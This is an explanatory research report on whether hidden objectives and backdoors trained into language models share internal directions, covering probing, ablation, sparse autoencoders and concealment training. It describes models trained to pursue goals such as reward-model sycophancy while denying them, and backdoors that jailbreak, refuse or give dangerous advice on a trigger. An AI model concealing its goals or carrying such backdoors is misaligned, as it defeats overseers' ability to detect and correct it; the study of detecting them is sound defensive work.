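# Whether hidden objectives trained into language models occupy independent, entangled or shared internal directions

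## Hidden objectives, internal directions and the three possible answers

A hidden objective is a goal that a language model acquired in training and that shapes its behaviour, but that it does not disclose, or denies, when asked. To study such goals, researchers train a known goal into an existing model, train the model not to reveal it, and then test methods for finding it. A model given a flaw on purpose in this way is called a *model organism*, by analogy with the flies and mice used in biology labs. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) explains that the planted flaw stands in for bad behaviour that might arise in training without anyone intending it.

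Some of the methods examine the model's internal computation. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and many properties of a text, such as whether it is cheerful or true, seem to correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. If hidden objectives also have directions, the directions for several objectives could be related in three ways. They might be independent, so that researchers could find and remove one without affecting the others. They might be entangled, meaning that they partly overlap. Or the objectives might all depend on one shared feature, and researchers would then want to know whether it represents something about the goals or only something about hiding them.

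### One objective, fifty-two behaviours

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is based on a standard stage of chatbot training. In this stage, a second AI, the reward model, is trained to score the chatbot's answers as a human judge would, and the chatbot shifts towards answers that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot that had learned what the mistakes were could get high scores for bad answers. The researchers made up 52 such mistakes, which they call biases. One of these made-up biases is that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

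Anthropic researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, on machine-written documents that presented all 52 biases as fact. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them. They held out the other five for testing, along with some new biases that they introduced only at test time. The model also catered to biases that they had not trained it to exploit.

That spread is the reason to say the model learned an objective rather than just the 47 odd habits it was trained on. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, they all please reward models, so the natural explanation for the five it was not trained on is a general goal of scoring well with reward models. Anthropic calls this goal RM-sycophancy.

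This model has dozens of behaviours but only one objective, so the number of behaviours does not indicate the number of objectives. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied a public copy of the model and found an internal feature that is active across many of the biases. Such a feature is evidence of how a single objective produces many behaviours, but it does not establish whether two different objectives would share a feature.

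The objective was not yet hidden, because when asked about its motives, the model would readily answer that it aimed for high scores. So the researchers also trained it never to give this reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

In a blind test that followed, four teams who did not know how Anthropic had trained the model had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and their breakthrough was finding a small set of documents about reward models in the training data. The fourth was the only team without access to that data. Anthropic advises against reading much into the results of four teams, and points out that a real model's training data may contain no set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

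### Reading and editing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes an *activation*, a vector of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer reads from and adds to the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token.

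A *direction* is a unit vector in this space along which some property may vary. The further an activation extends along the direction, the more of the property is present. Some properties need several directions, and all combinations of those directions form a *subspace*. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates two versions of the idea that models represent properties as directions. The weak version, that some properties have approximate directions, has plenty of support. Braun considers the strong version, that all or nearly all properties do, almost certainly false for current language models. A hidden objective may therefore have no single direction, so we should not assume that each objective has one when we ask about several.

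The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations over texts that show a property and subtract the average over texts that do not. This *mean-difference direction* takes little compute and often works. But Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the difference is zero if the two groups of activations have the same average but a different spread.

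A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, and a linear probe does this with a single direction at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats linear probes as useful clues that need causal tests alongside them.

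Two such tests recur in this research, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for both. *Steering* replaces the activation x with x + αr, where r is the direction and the number α sets how hard to push along it (a negative α pushes the opposite way). *Ablation* replaces x with x − (x·r)r. The product x·r measures how far the activation extends along r, so the formula removes only that part. If the behaviour disappears after ablation, the model was relying on something along r.

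Unlike probes and mean differences, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for. It is a separate network that learns a very large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a combination of a few of them. People then work out what a feature means by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The approximation loses a good deal of information, which could include an objective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment that replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power.

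SAEs did well in the Anthropic audit, though one of the successes could have been achieved without them. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It fed the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for texts similar to that sentence worked equally well. The chocolate omelette recipe is better evidence for SAEs, because searching the training data with it turns up only more recipes. Features about reward-model biases are active inside the model while it writes the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they help cause the model to include chocolate. So at least one hidden objective has left internal traces of its content that researchers can both read and manipulate. Because it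 covered only one objective in one model, the study could not show how the traces of two objectives relate.

The last tool is the *LoRA adapter*, a small set of weight changes that researchers train on top of a frozen base model. It is "low-rank", meaning that an adapter of rank 64 can change each weight matrix it modifies along at most 64 directions. Because the base model stays the same, researchers can remove an adapter or add several together.

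### More features than dimensions

A space of several thousand dimensions can have only several thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more features than that. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, it stored more than two, so their directions could not all be at right angles. This causes interference, because an active feature then looks like faint activity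 in features whose directions overlap with its own. The interference does little harm when features are rare, since overlapping features seldom need to be active together. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Braun calls two directions entangled whenever they are not at right angles, because a change along one then also changes the other. Under superposition, nearly all features are at least slightly entangled in this sense. In 8,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Calling two hidden objectives "entangled" is therefore useful only if it means that they overlap more than unrelated features do.

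Superposition can also make a probe miss a direction that exists. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes in a setting where the true features were known. With 10,000 features, the probes scored below 0.1 out of 1 for recovering them, although every feature had a direction. A slower method that started from the correct dictionary of directions reached at least 97% accuracy on the same kind of problem. SAEs did not help, because many of their learned directions were substantially wrong. A probe's failure to find a direction for an objective is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

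### Three answers, and a fourth

A model might have two hidden objectives, to flatter users and to secretly favour a certain country. The objectives are *independent* if researchers can read and remove each one separately, so that ablating the direction for flattery leaves the favouritism as strong as before. They are *shared* if both rely on one common feature, so that ablating it weakens both. They are *entangled* if they partly overlap, so that removing one weakens the other without eliminating it. The next section gives measurable criteria for each case.

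A hidden objective has at least two parts, the goal the model pursues and its concealment of that goal, but the discussion above treats them as one.

Training usually adds the behaviour first and its concealment second. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. After the first round of training, the models' answers to direct questions often revealed the behaviour. The researchers therefore collected prompts that had produced such answers, rewrote the answers to remove whatever revealed the behaviour, and trained a second LoRA adapter on the rewritten answers while keeping the first frozen. The models then revealed their behaviours much less often but still had them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which repeats the procedure,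 calls the first round installation training and the second concealment training.

The behaviour can thus occur without concealment, and the Anthropic audit gives tentative evidence of the same separation. When the researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, the lines it wrote for the user were much less secretive, and one was a direct question about the hidden objective. The model could still draw on the content of the objective, and the concealment seems to have been tied mainly to the assistant role.

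This evidence does not prove that goal and concealment have separate directions inside the model. The second AuditBench adapter does not isolate concealment, because its training data also included demonstrations of the behaviour. In Anthropic's model, hiding the objective partly serves the objective, because the model had learned that reward models penalise admissions. Goal and concealment could be hard to separate there even in principle.

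Still, the distinction allows a fourth possibility, in which the objectives are independent but share a *concealment signal*, meaning internal activity that marks hiding or denying something, regardless of what it is. This case is easy to mistake for a shared objective. Suppose a probe trained on the flattering model is applied unchanged to the model with the secret loyalty and flags it. The probe may have detected a feature common to both goals, or it may equally have detected that both models are concealing something.

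Which of these answers is true determines how many hidden objectives a single detector or intervention could work on. The objectives that worry people most are the ones nobody has identified, so there are no examples of them to train a probe on. If objectives share a feature, a detector built from known cases could catch unknown ones, and ablating that feature might weaken them all. If they are fully independent, a detector would catch only the objectives it was trained on. If they share only a concealment signal, a detector would show that the model is hiding something but not what, and an intervention might get the model to disclose its objective without removing it.

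A related behaviour offers some precedent for the hopeful case. OpenAI fine-tuned models on wrong answers in particular subject areas, which made them misbehave more broadly, and found that one group of internal features could be used to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. It proposes using such methods as an early-warning system. Those models had no secret goal to protect, so the result shows how a shared feature could be useful, but not whether hidden objectives have one. In AuditBench, however, when Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI investigator steer the suspect models with a general honesty direction, computed from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, its success rate at naming the hidden behaviour fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The experiment did not test a concealment signal found in the models themselves, but apparently a general honesty direction cannot simply be used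 in place of one.

### Several models or one

Researchers can set up the comparison in two ways, which suit different questions. The first is to train several models from the same base, each with one objective, as in AuditBench. Its 14 behaviours, two installation methods and two methods of concealment training give 56 models, all built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. The advantage of this setup is that researchers know which model has which objective.

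The drawback is that the objectives never have to coexist in one model. Two models trained from the same base may each use the same existing feature, which would make the objectives look shared even though a single model with both might have had to keep them separate. Comparing the models also assumes that a direction means the same thing in each of them after training, which is plausible for small adapters but needs checking. Finally, every AuditBench model learned to play a fictitious AI named PRISM-4, so a direction found in all of them could be related to that role rather than to their secrecy.

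The other arrangement is *one model with several objectives*. Only this arrangement directly tests whether removing one objective leaves the others intact. It is also closer to the worry about real systems, which could pick up more than one bad goal during long training. Studies of it are much rarer, and most of the evidence in the following sections comes from separately trained models or from related behaviours. A shortcut is to train two objectives separately as LoRA adapters and add both to the same base model. If both objectives survive the addition, the combined model contains both, but each was learned without the other present.

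## How probing and ablation would tell the three cases apart

Suppose researchers have estimated a direction for each of two hidden objectives, A and B. They can compare the directions geometrically, test whether A's detector also detects B, or remove A's direction and see how B's behaviour changes. Each comparison misses something, and the same pair of objectives can look independent in one and shared in another.

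### The measurements

The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine between two directions is −1 when they are opposite. Two subspaces have several *principal angles* between them. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each later angle is between the closest pair at right angles to the pairs already chosen. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) gives the calculation. If the columns of the matrices P and Q are orthonormal directions spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles. The mean of the squared cosines is an overlap score between 0 and 1. A line and a plane have only one principal angle, so their score is 1 whenever the line lies inside the plane, even though the plane also contains directions outside the line.

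A *transfer matrix* has a row for each objective used to train a probe and a column for each objective used to test the probes. The entry in row A and column B is an AUROC score, the chance that the probe trained on A ranks a random example of B above a random example without B. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The diagonal holds the in-domain scores, for probes tested on new examples of the objective they were trained on.

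Ablation removes the component of an activation h along a unit vector v, using the projection from the previous section, h' = h − (h·v)v. To ablate a subspace, researchers subtract the component along each vector in an orthonormal basis. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied ablation at every layer and every token so that the model could never represent the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that if researchers ablate at only one layer, later layers can write the component back in.

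A *cross-ablation matrix* records what ablating each objective's direction does to each behaviour. Let s(B) be how often the model pursues B on a set of test prompts, and s(B | A) how often it does so with A's direction ablated. The entry in row A and column B is

C(A, B) = [s(B) − s(B | A)] / s(B),

which is 0 if the ablation has no effect and 1 if the behaviour disappears. The experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives an idea of realistic values. Ablating a direction for derailed answers reduced them from 21 of 50 to 9, a diagonal entry of 0.57. Ablating a random direction left 19, which is an entry of 0.10, so with 50 prompts an off-diagonal entry of that size means nothing. For hidden objectives researchers need a second matrix of the same form, with the rate at which the model denies its objective in place of the rate at which it pursues it.

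There is a cheaper version that uses probes in place of behaviour. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2025 or later)

A paper published in November 2026 applied this method to an image network. Each linear readout estimated one of two quantities from the network's activations. The experiment removed the other quantity's subspace and measured how much worse the readout became, without retraining it. Keeping the readout fixed tests whether an existing reader depends on the removed subspace, whereas retraining it would test whether any information about the quantity remains.

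### What each case predicts

| Case | Cosine of the two directions | Transfer AUROC | Ablating A's direction | Ablating what A and B have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No higher than for unrelated training | Near 0.5 | B continues as before | Nothing to ablate |
| Entangled | Clearly higher than that, but below 1 | Between 0.5 and the in-domain score, perhaps unequal in the two directions | B weakens but survives | Both weaken |
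| Shared | Near 1 | Near the in-domain score | B disappears along with A | Both disappear |
| Independent goals, shared concealment signal | High while the models conceal, low once they admit their goals | High while the models conceal, near 0.5 once they admit their goals | The model still pursues B but denies it less | The models admit both goals and still pursue them |

Entangled objectives can affect each other unequally, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. Suppose A uses a single direction and B uses a plane that contains it. Ablating B's plane removes A, while ablating A's direction leaves B with the rest of its plane. The effects are also unequal if B has a backup route and A has none.

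A transfer score far below 0.5 means that the two objectives are not independent but related, with opposite signs, along whatever feature the probe detects. A probe with no information about B ranks its examples at random and scores about 0.5, whereas a probe that scores 0.15 ranks most of them backwards. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which studies deception that models were instructed to commit, reports that one probe scored 0.147 on a different kind of deception. The feature may be something trivial, such as length. If the examples of A are longer than their comparison texts and the examples of B are shorter, a probe that detects length will rank B backwards. Ablation cannot reveal the reversal, because the formula gives the same result for v and −v.

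### A worked example

Let u₁, u₂ and c be unit vectors at right angles to one another, and let the two objectives have the directions

a = 0.6u₁ + 0.8c and b = 0.6u₂ + 0.8c.

Each vector has a part of its own, with length 0.6, and a part along c, with length 0.8. Both vectors have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Ablating a turns b into b − 0.64a, which keeps 59% of b's squared length (1 − 0.64² = 0.59). Ablating c turns a and b into 0.6u₁ and 0.6u₂. Each keeps only 36% of its squared length, and the remainders are at right angles, so the two directions no longer have anything in common.

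Probes would make the overlap look larger. Suppose the activations have equal, normally distributed noise in every direction, and the probe for A has an in-domain AUROC of 0.99. Along a, the gap between examples with and without the objective is 0.64 times as wide for B as for A, which gives a transfer score of about 0.93. A reader who saw 0.99 and 0.93 might well conclude that the objectives share one feature. The probe for B would still score about 0.96 after a is ablated. AUROC changes little near the top of its range, so high transfer scores do not distinguish entangled objectives from shared ones very well.

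The change in behaviour might not be proportional to the overlap either. If the model pursues B only when the activation along b exceeds some threshold, losing 41% of the squared length could end the behaviour or leave it unchanged.

### Telling the goal from its concealment

The vectors in the example fit two different explanations. In the first, u₁ represents the content of objective A and c represents concealment. These two separate features are always active together because training taught the model to pursue the goal and hide it. In the second, the model has a single feature for pursuing A, which points along 0.6u₁ + 0.8c, and c has nothing to do with concealment.

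The usual measurement gives the same result in both cases. The mean difference from a model with no objective is *a* for the model with A and *b* for the model with the other objective, so the cosine and the transfer scores are also the same.

A *2×2 design* varies the objective and the concealment separately. It needs a model that has the objective and conceals it, one that has the objective and admits it, and two models without the objective. One of these conceals something harmless, such as a code word, and the other discloses it. Measured from the last of these, the average activations along u₁ and c would be:

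| Model | Separate features | One blended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Objective A, concealed | 0.6u₁ + 0.8c | 0.6u₁ + 0.8c |
| Objective A, admitted | 0.6u₁ | 0.6u₁ + 0.8c |
| No objective, code word concealed | 0.8c | 0 |
| No objective, code word disclosed | 0 | 0 |

If the features are separate, the component along the concealment direction c disappears when the model admits its goal and appears when a model hides a harmless code word. If there is one blended feature, it stays active as long as the model pursues A, even after admitting it. A feature could also be active only when the model both has the objective and hides it. Researchers would see this as an interaction, meaning that the effect of concealment on the activations depends on whether the model has the objective.

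Ablating c then gives the causal test. With separate features, the model should admit the goal when asked and pursue it as much as before. With a blended feature, the pursuit should weaken too, since the feature has lost 64% of its squared length. Cross-ablation gives a similar contrast. Removing A's direction from b leaves b − 0.64a = −0.384u₁ + 0.6u₂ + 0.288c. The part along u₂ is intact, while the part along c has fallen from 0.8 to 0.288. If c represents concealment, ablating A's direction should make the model more open about B without making it pursue B any less. The ablation also adds a negative u₁ component that b did not have.

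To run this test, researchers must first find c, which is not in the span of a and b. If the features are separate, they can get c directly from the code-word models. They can also estimate it by averaging the directions of many objectives, because the parts specific to each objective partly cancel out. If every objective's direction has the same form as a and b, the average of two has a cosine of 0.88 with c, and the average of 14, the number of behaviours in AuditBench, has a cosine of 0.98. The average would also contain anything else the models have in common, such as the PRISM-4 role.

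No published study seems to have filled all four cells for a hidden objective. AuditBench fills some of them, because its models exist before and after concealment training. For a fair comparison, the admitting model would also need a second round of training, on answers that disclose the goal. The nearest complete design concerns refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts prompts by whether they look harmful and whether the model refused, with 50 test prompts for each combination. This separates how a request looks from how the model responds. The refusal directions it found are entangled in this report's sense, because they differ geometrically but share a large common component, and ablating a direction built from all 11 of its refusal categories suppressed refusal broadly.

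### Counting directions

Probing can also help show how many directions carry a signal, since several directions can each carry part of the information about one label. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear probe, projects its direction out of the activations, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until the probes do no better than chance.

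The number of rounds can be far higher than the number of directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender information from word vectors with a single projection along the mean difference, and this worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP. Extra rounds are needed because a probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference. A probe gives little weight to noisy directions, even where the two groups differ along them, so projecting out its direction leaves some of the difference that the next probe can still use.

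*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces INLP's repeated rounds with a formula. It proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. (The proof measures success by a convex loss, the kind of error score researchers normally use to train classifiers.) The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. Of the linear edits that make the class averages equal, this one changes the activations least. In a test on BERT, an older Google language model, the label was a word's part of speech, with 18 classes. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

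*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, though, that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no label, however the model represents the property. Researchers who label activations only as "has a hidden objective" or "has none" will therefore always find that removing one direction is enough.

The worked example shows how this could mislead. With equal numbers of examples of A and B, the mean difference for the pooled label is (a + b)/2. Projecting that direction out leaves (a − b)/2 for A and (b − a)/2 for B. These remainders cancel in the average, so the pooled label is erased. Yet each objective retains 18% of its squared length, and a probe could still tell A from B.

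Researchers learn more by keeping a separate label for each objective and examining the mean differences together. For a and b, 82% of the total squared length lies along their sum and 18% along their difference. The split would be 50/50 for independent objectives of equal strength and 100/0 for a single shared direction. Researchers could also erase only A's label and test how much of B survives.

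AUROC can be misleading for that last test. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every example without the objective scores 0 on some direction, while 90% of the examples with it score −1 and 10% score 9. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.1.

### What the tests can miss

A probe may read information that the model does not use. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind a form of flattery in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction scored 0.778, and ablating it made the model switch to a wrong answer 4.8 percentage points less often, a relative reduction of about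 27%. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction also passed, at 0.710, but ablating it had no detectable effect. The switching rate rose by an estimated 1.4 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to +4.8), so a small reduction remains possible. The BERT experiment in *LEACE* found a similar mismatch. Probes for part of speech work best in the earlier layers, but erasing the information did the most harm in layer 11.

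The opposite error, mistaking shared objectives for independent ones, occurs when a model has several routes to the same behaviour. Suppose A and B can each use either of two shared features. Ablating one feature leaves both behaviours intact, so the objectives look independent even though they share both features. The error is visible on the diagonal of the cross-ablation matrix, because ablating A's own direction also leaves A intact. A zero off the diagonal is evidence of independence only if the diagonal entry in the same row is large.

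The timing of an ablation also matters. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that becomes broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in one subject. Ablating one subspace throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but ablating it after ordinary training removed only 36% of the misalignment. The model may have developed other ways to produce misaligned answers by then, or the later ablation may be a weaker operation, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Almost all work on hidden objectives ablates after training, when a failed ablation is harder to interpret.

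Ablation can also damage the model in general, which makes independent objectives look shared because both get worse. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating the mean-difference direction for refusal in Google's Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating a direction optimised to leave harmless requests unaffected lowered the score only to 56.7. Such damage is a particular problem here because a model that has become less truthful might also deny its objective more often. The method of removal also matters. When researchers erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B at every layer, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that does less to preserve other features. A random erasure of the same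 size had no effect. A cross-ablation matrix therefore needs at least one extra column for an ability unrelated to either objective.

Directions at right angles can still interact. If a·b = 0, ablating b leaves the component along a unchanged at that point in the model. But the next layer computes a non-linear function of the whole activation, so removing b may reduce what that layer adds along a. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the mean-difference direction and found that ablating either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers.

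Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one does not change the cosine between the model's activations and the other at any layer considered. By adding this condition to the optimisation, they found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal further, and ablating four or more suppressed it better than ablating the mean-difference direction. So a single behaviour can have several independent mechanisms, and independent directions do not prove that there are independent objectives.

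Steering experiments also show that the angle between two vectors doesn't determine whether their effects are related. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a model towards one behaviour also induced another, and removing the overlap between the two vectors did not stop this. Braun found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered the same behaviour about equally well. A and B could therefore have a low cosine similarity and still do much the same thing.

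A clean result at one layer can have more than one explanation. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two groups of features in Gemma 2 9B, one for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing questions about the model itself. At layer 20, the two kinds of refusal were separable, which could mean two separate circuits or two early classifiers that feed into a common later step. By layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also affected refusals of questions about the model. Two hidden objectives could likewise be independent in the middle layers but share the late-layer components that produce a denial.

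### How much overlap is more than chance

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Small random subspaces are also nearly at right angles. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) calculated an average principal angle of 88.7° between them in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 between the directions for two hidden objectives would look like strong evidence of overlap.

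The standard is too low, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If most of their variation were spread evenly over just 50 directions, two mean differences that were only sampling noise would typically have a cosine of 1/√50, or about 0.14. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, addresses this by comparing its language subspaces with both random directions and the directions of greatest variation, which it computes without language labels.

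Even that does not account for what training does to a model regardless of its content. The better control is a matched harmless fine-tune, which uses the same base model, adapter size and amount of data but teaches something innocuous. For AuditBench, the control should also play PRISM-4. In Nadaf, three adapters trained on different kinds of bad advice shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a sharing score of 0.90. Random adapters matched to the real ones scored 0.11, which is eight times the 0.014 expected from pure chance but still far below 0.90. In the same work, training on a mixture of bad data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units, but training on a harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2, so only about a tenth of the rise was specific to bad data.

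Probes need their own controls. Aamir and Bin Adil shuffled the labels among answers to the same question and refitted the direction to measure how well the procedure scores when there is nothing to find. They also tested the procedure on an easy distinction, whether the user had objected at all. It scored 1.000 in all eight models, so their failures to find a direction in smaller models were not due to a broken method. When they searched up to 1,920 positions in a model for the best score, they also used the best score across positions for the shuffled labels. Studies of hidden objectives that report only the best layer need the same correction.

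Researchers estimate directions from limited data, so even two estimates of the same direction will have a cosine below 1. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data and got a cosine of 0.82 between the two estimates. If the estimates for A and B were equally noisy, we could expect a cosine of at most 0.82 even if A and B shared a single direction, and the 0.64 in the worked example would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.78.

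## The case for one mechanism shared by many trained behaviours

Fine-tuning seldom has to build a new behaviour from scratch. A base model can already refuse requests, write French and speak as a villain in a story, so training may only need to bring out one of these abilities at the wrong moment. If many trained behaviours arise this way, they could all depend on the same few internal features. Researchers who found those features in known cases could then look for them in unknown ones.

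Two bodies of evidence support this view. One comes from *backdoors*, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The other comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely. Almost none of these models were trained to conceal or deny what they do. A backdoor goes unnoticed because nobody has typed the trigger, and an emergently misaligned model misbehaves openly. The evidence therefore bears on whether trained behaviours share a mechanism, and much less on concealment. Tests of lie probes on models with hidden goals are more relevant to concealment.

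### Five features for seven backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, implanted seven backdoors, each in its own copy of a model. When its trigger appears, the jailbreak copy complies with harmful requests, the refusal copy turns down harmless ones, and the "watching" copy replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" to any prompt. Another copy gives dangerous advice if the prompt names a certain country. In the paper's example, it recommends vinegar for a child in Singapore who has swallowed bleach. Two copies misjudge whether a text is positive or negative, one after LoRA training and the other after BadEdit, which writes the backdoor directly into the weights. The last copy is password-locked and refuses every request unless the prompt contains its trigger, the password.

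To find the features behind a backdoor, the researchers gave 100 triggered prompts to both the clean model and the backdoored copy, and used an SAE to convert the activations into features. The shift of feature i is

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model),

where zᵢ is how active the feature is. Because both models read the same prompts, the shift must come from the change in weights. Mahmoud and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shifts for each of three source behaviours (jailbreak, password-locking and watching), and kept every feature that appeared on at least two of the three lists. In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, five features qualified. The SAE has about 65,000 features, so three random lists of ten would have only 0.005 features in common on average.

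They then steered with one feature at a time, subtracting its direction on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor stopped working and adding it on clean prompts to see whether the behaviour appeared without the trigger. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage reduction in the backdoor's success rate, and the second is how often the behaviour appeared on clean prompts. They chose the features without using the last four behaviours.

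| Behaviour | F33881 | F3459 | F40485 | F25828 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 / 44 | 98 / 58 | 16 / 68 | 89 / 2 | 56 / 72 |
| Watching (source) | 8 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 97 / 98 | 100 / 47 |
| Password-locking (source) | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 44 / 11 | 0 / 1 | 68 / 5 | 100 / 39 | 30 / 3 |
| Country | 79 / 13 | 14 / 78 | 8 / 14 | 81 / 0 | 65 / 29 |
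| Sentiment, LoRA | 96 / 76 | 0 / 89 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 65 |
| Sentiment, BadEdit | 42 / 30 | 22 / 10 | 7 / 26 | 5 / 13 | 3 / 11 |

Subtracting F25828 cut jailbreaks from one backdoor by 89% and eliminated the unwanted refusals caused by another. Because these backdoors have opposite effects on refusal, F25828 can't simply represent harm or refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features act as a mode switch, moving the model from its normal behaviour to whatever the attacker trained. Such a switch would not encode the behaviour itself, so a detector based on it, like one based on a concealment signal, could not identify the objective.

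To detect backdoors, they trained a classifier on the ten features that shifted most under the jailbreak backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The published averages include the jailbreak backdoor itself, leave out BadEdit, and use the better of two classifiers for each model. The last column below gives averages recalculated from the paper's full results without the jailbreak backdoor.

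| Model | Best single feature (AUROC) | Classifier, as published | Classifier, without jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.675 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.558 |

On five of the six models, a classifier trained only on jailbreaks ranked triggered prompts from other backdoors above clean prompts clearly more often than chance. Its scores are well below what a usable detector would need, and on Llama they are close to chance. One passage in the appendix can also be read as describing a separate classifier for each backdoored model, in which case the scores would not measure transfer at all. The single-feature scores are higher, but if the researchers picked the best feature separately for each behaviour, they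 needed labelled examples of the backdoor they were trying to detect.

The last experiment used *concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT ablates chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so training cannot use them. Mahmoud and colleagues ablated the shared features while training each backdoor into the model. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor from 95% to 3%, the watching backdoor from 100% to 0%, the country backdoor from 89% to 2%, and the sentiment backdoor from 100% to about 9%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, and in Gemma 3 4B the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

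### One switch or several

The steering results suggest partial overlap by the previous section's criteria, with several features each serving some of the seven backdoors. Subtracting F59906 ended the watching behaviour but had no effect on the LoRA-trained sentiment backdoor, whereas subtracting F33881 reduced the sentiment backdoor by 96% and watching by only 8%. If all seven backdoors depended on one switch, a feature that turned off one of them should turn off the rest.

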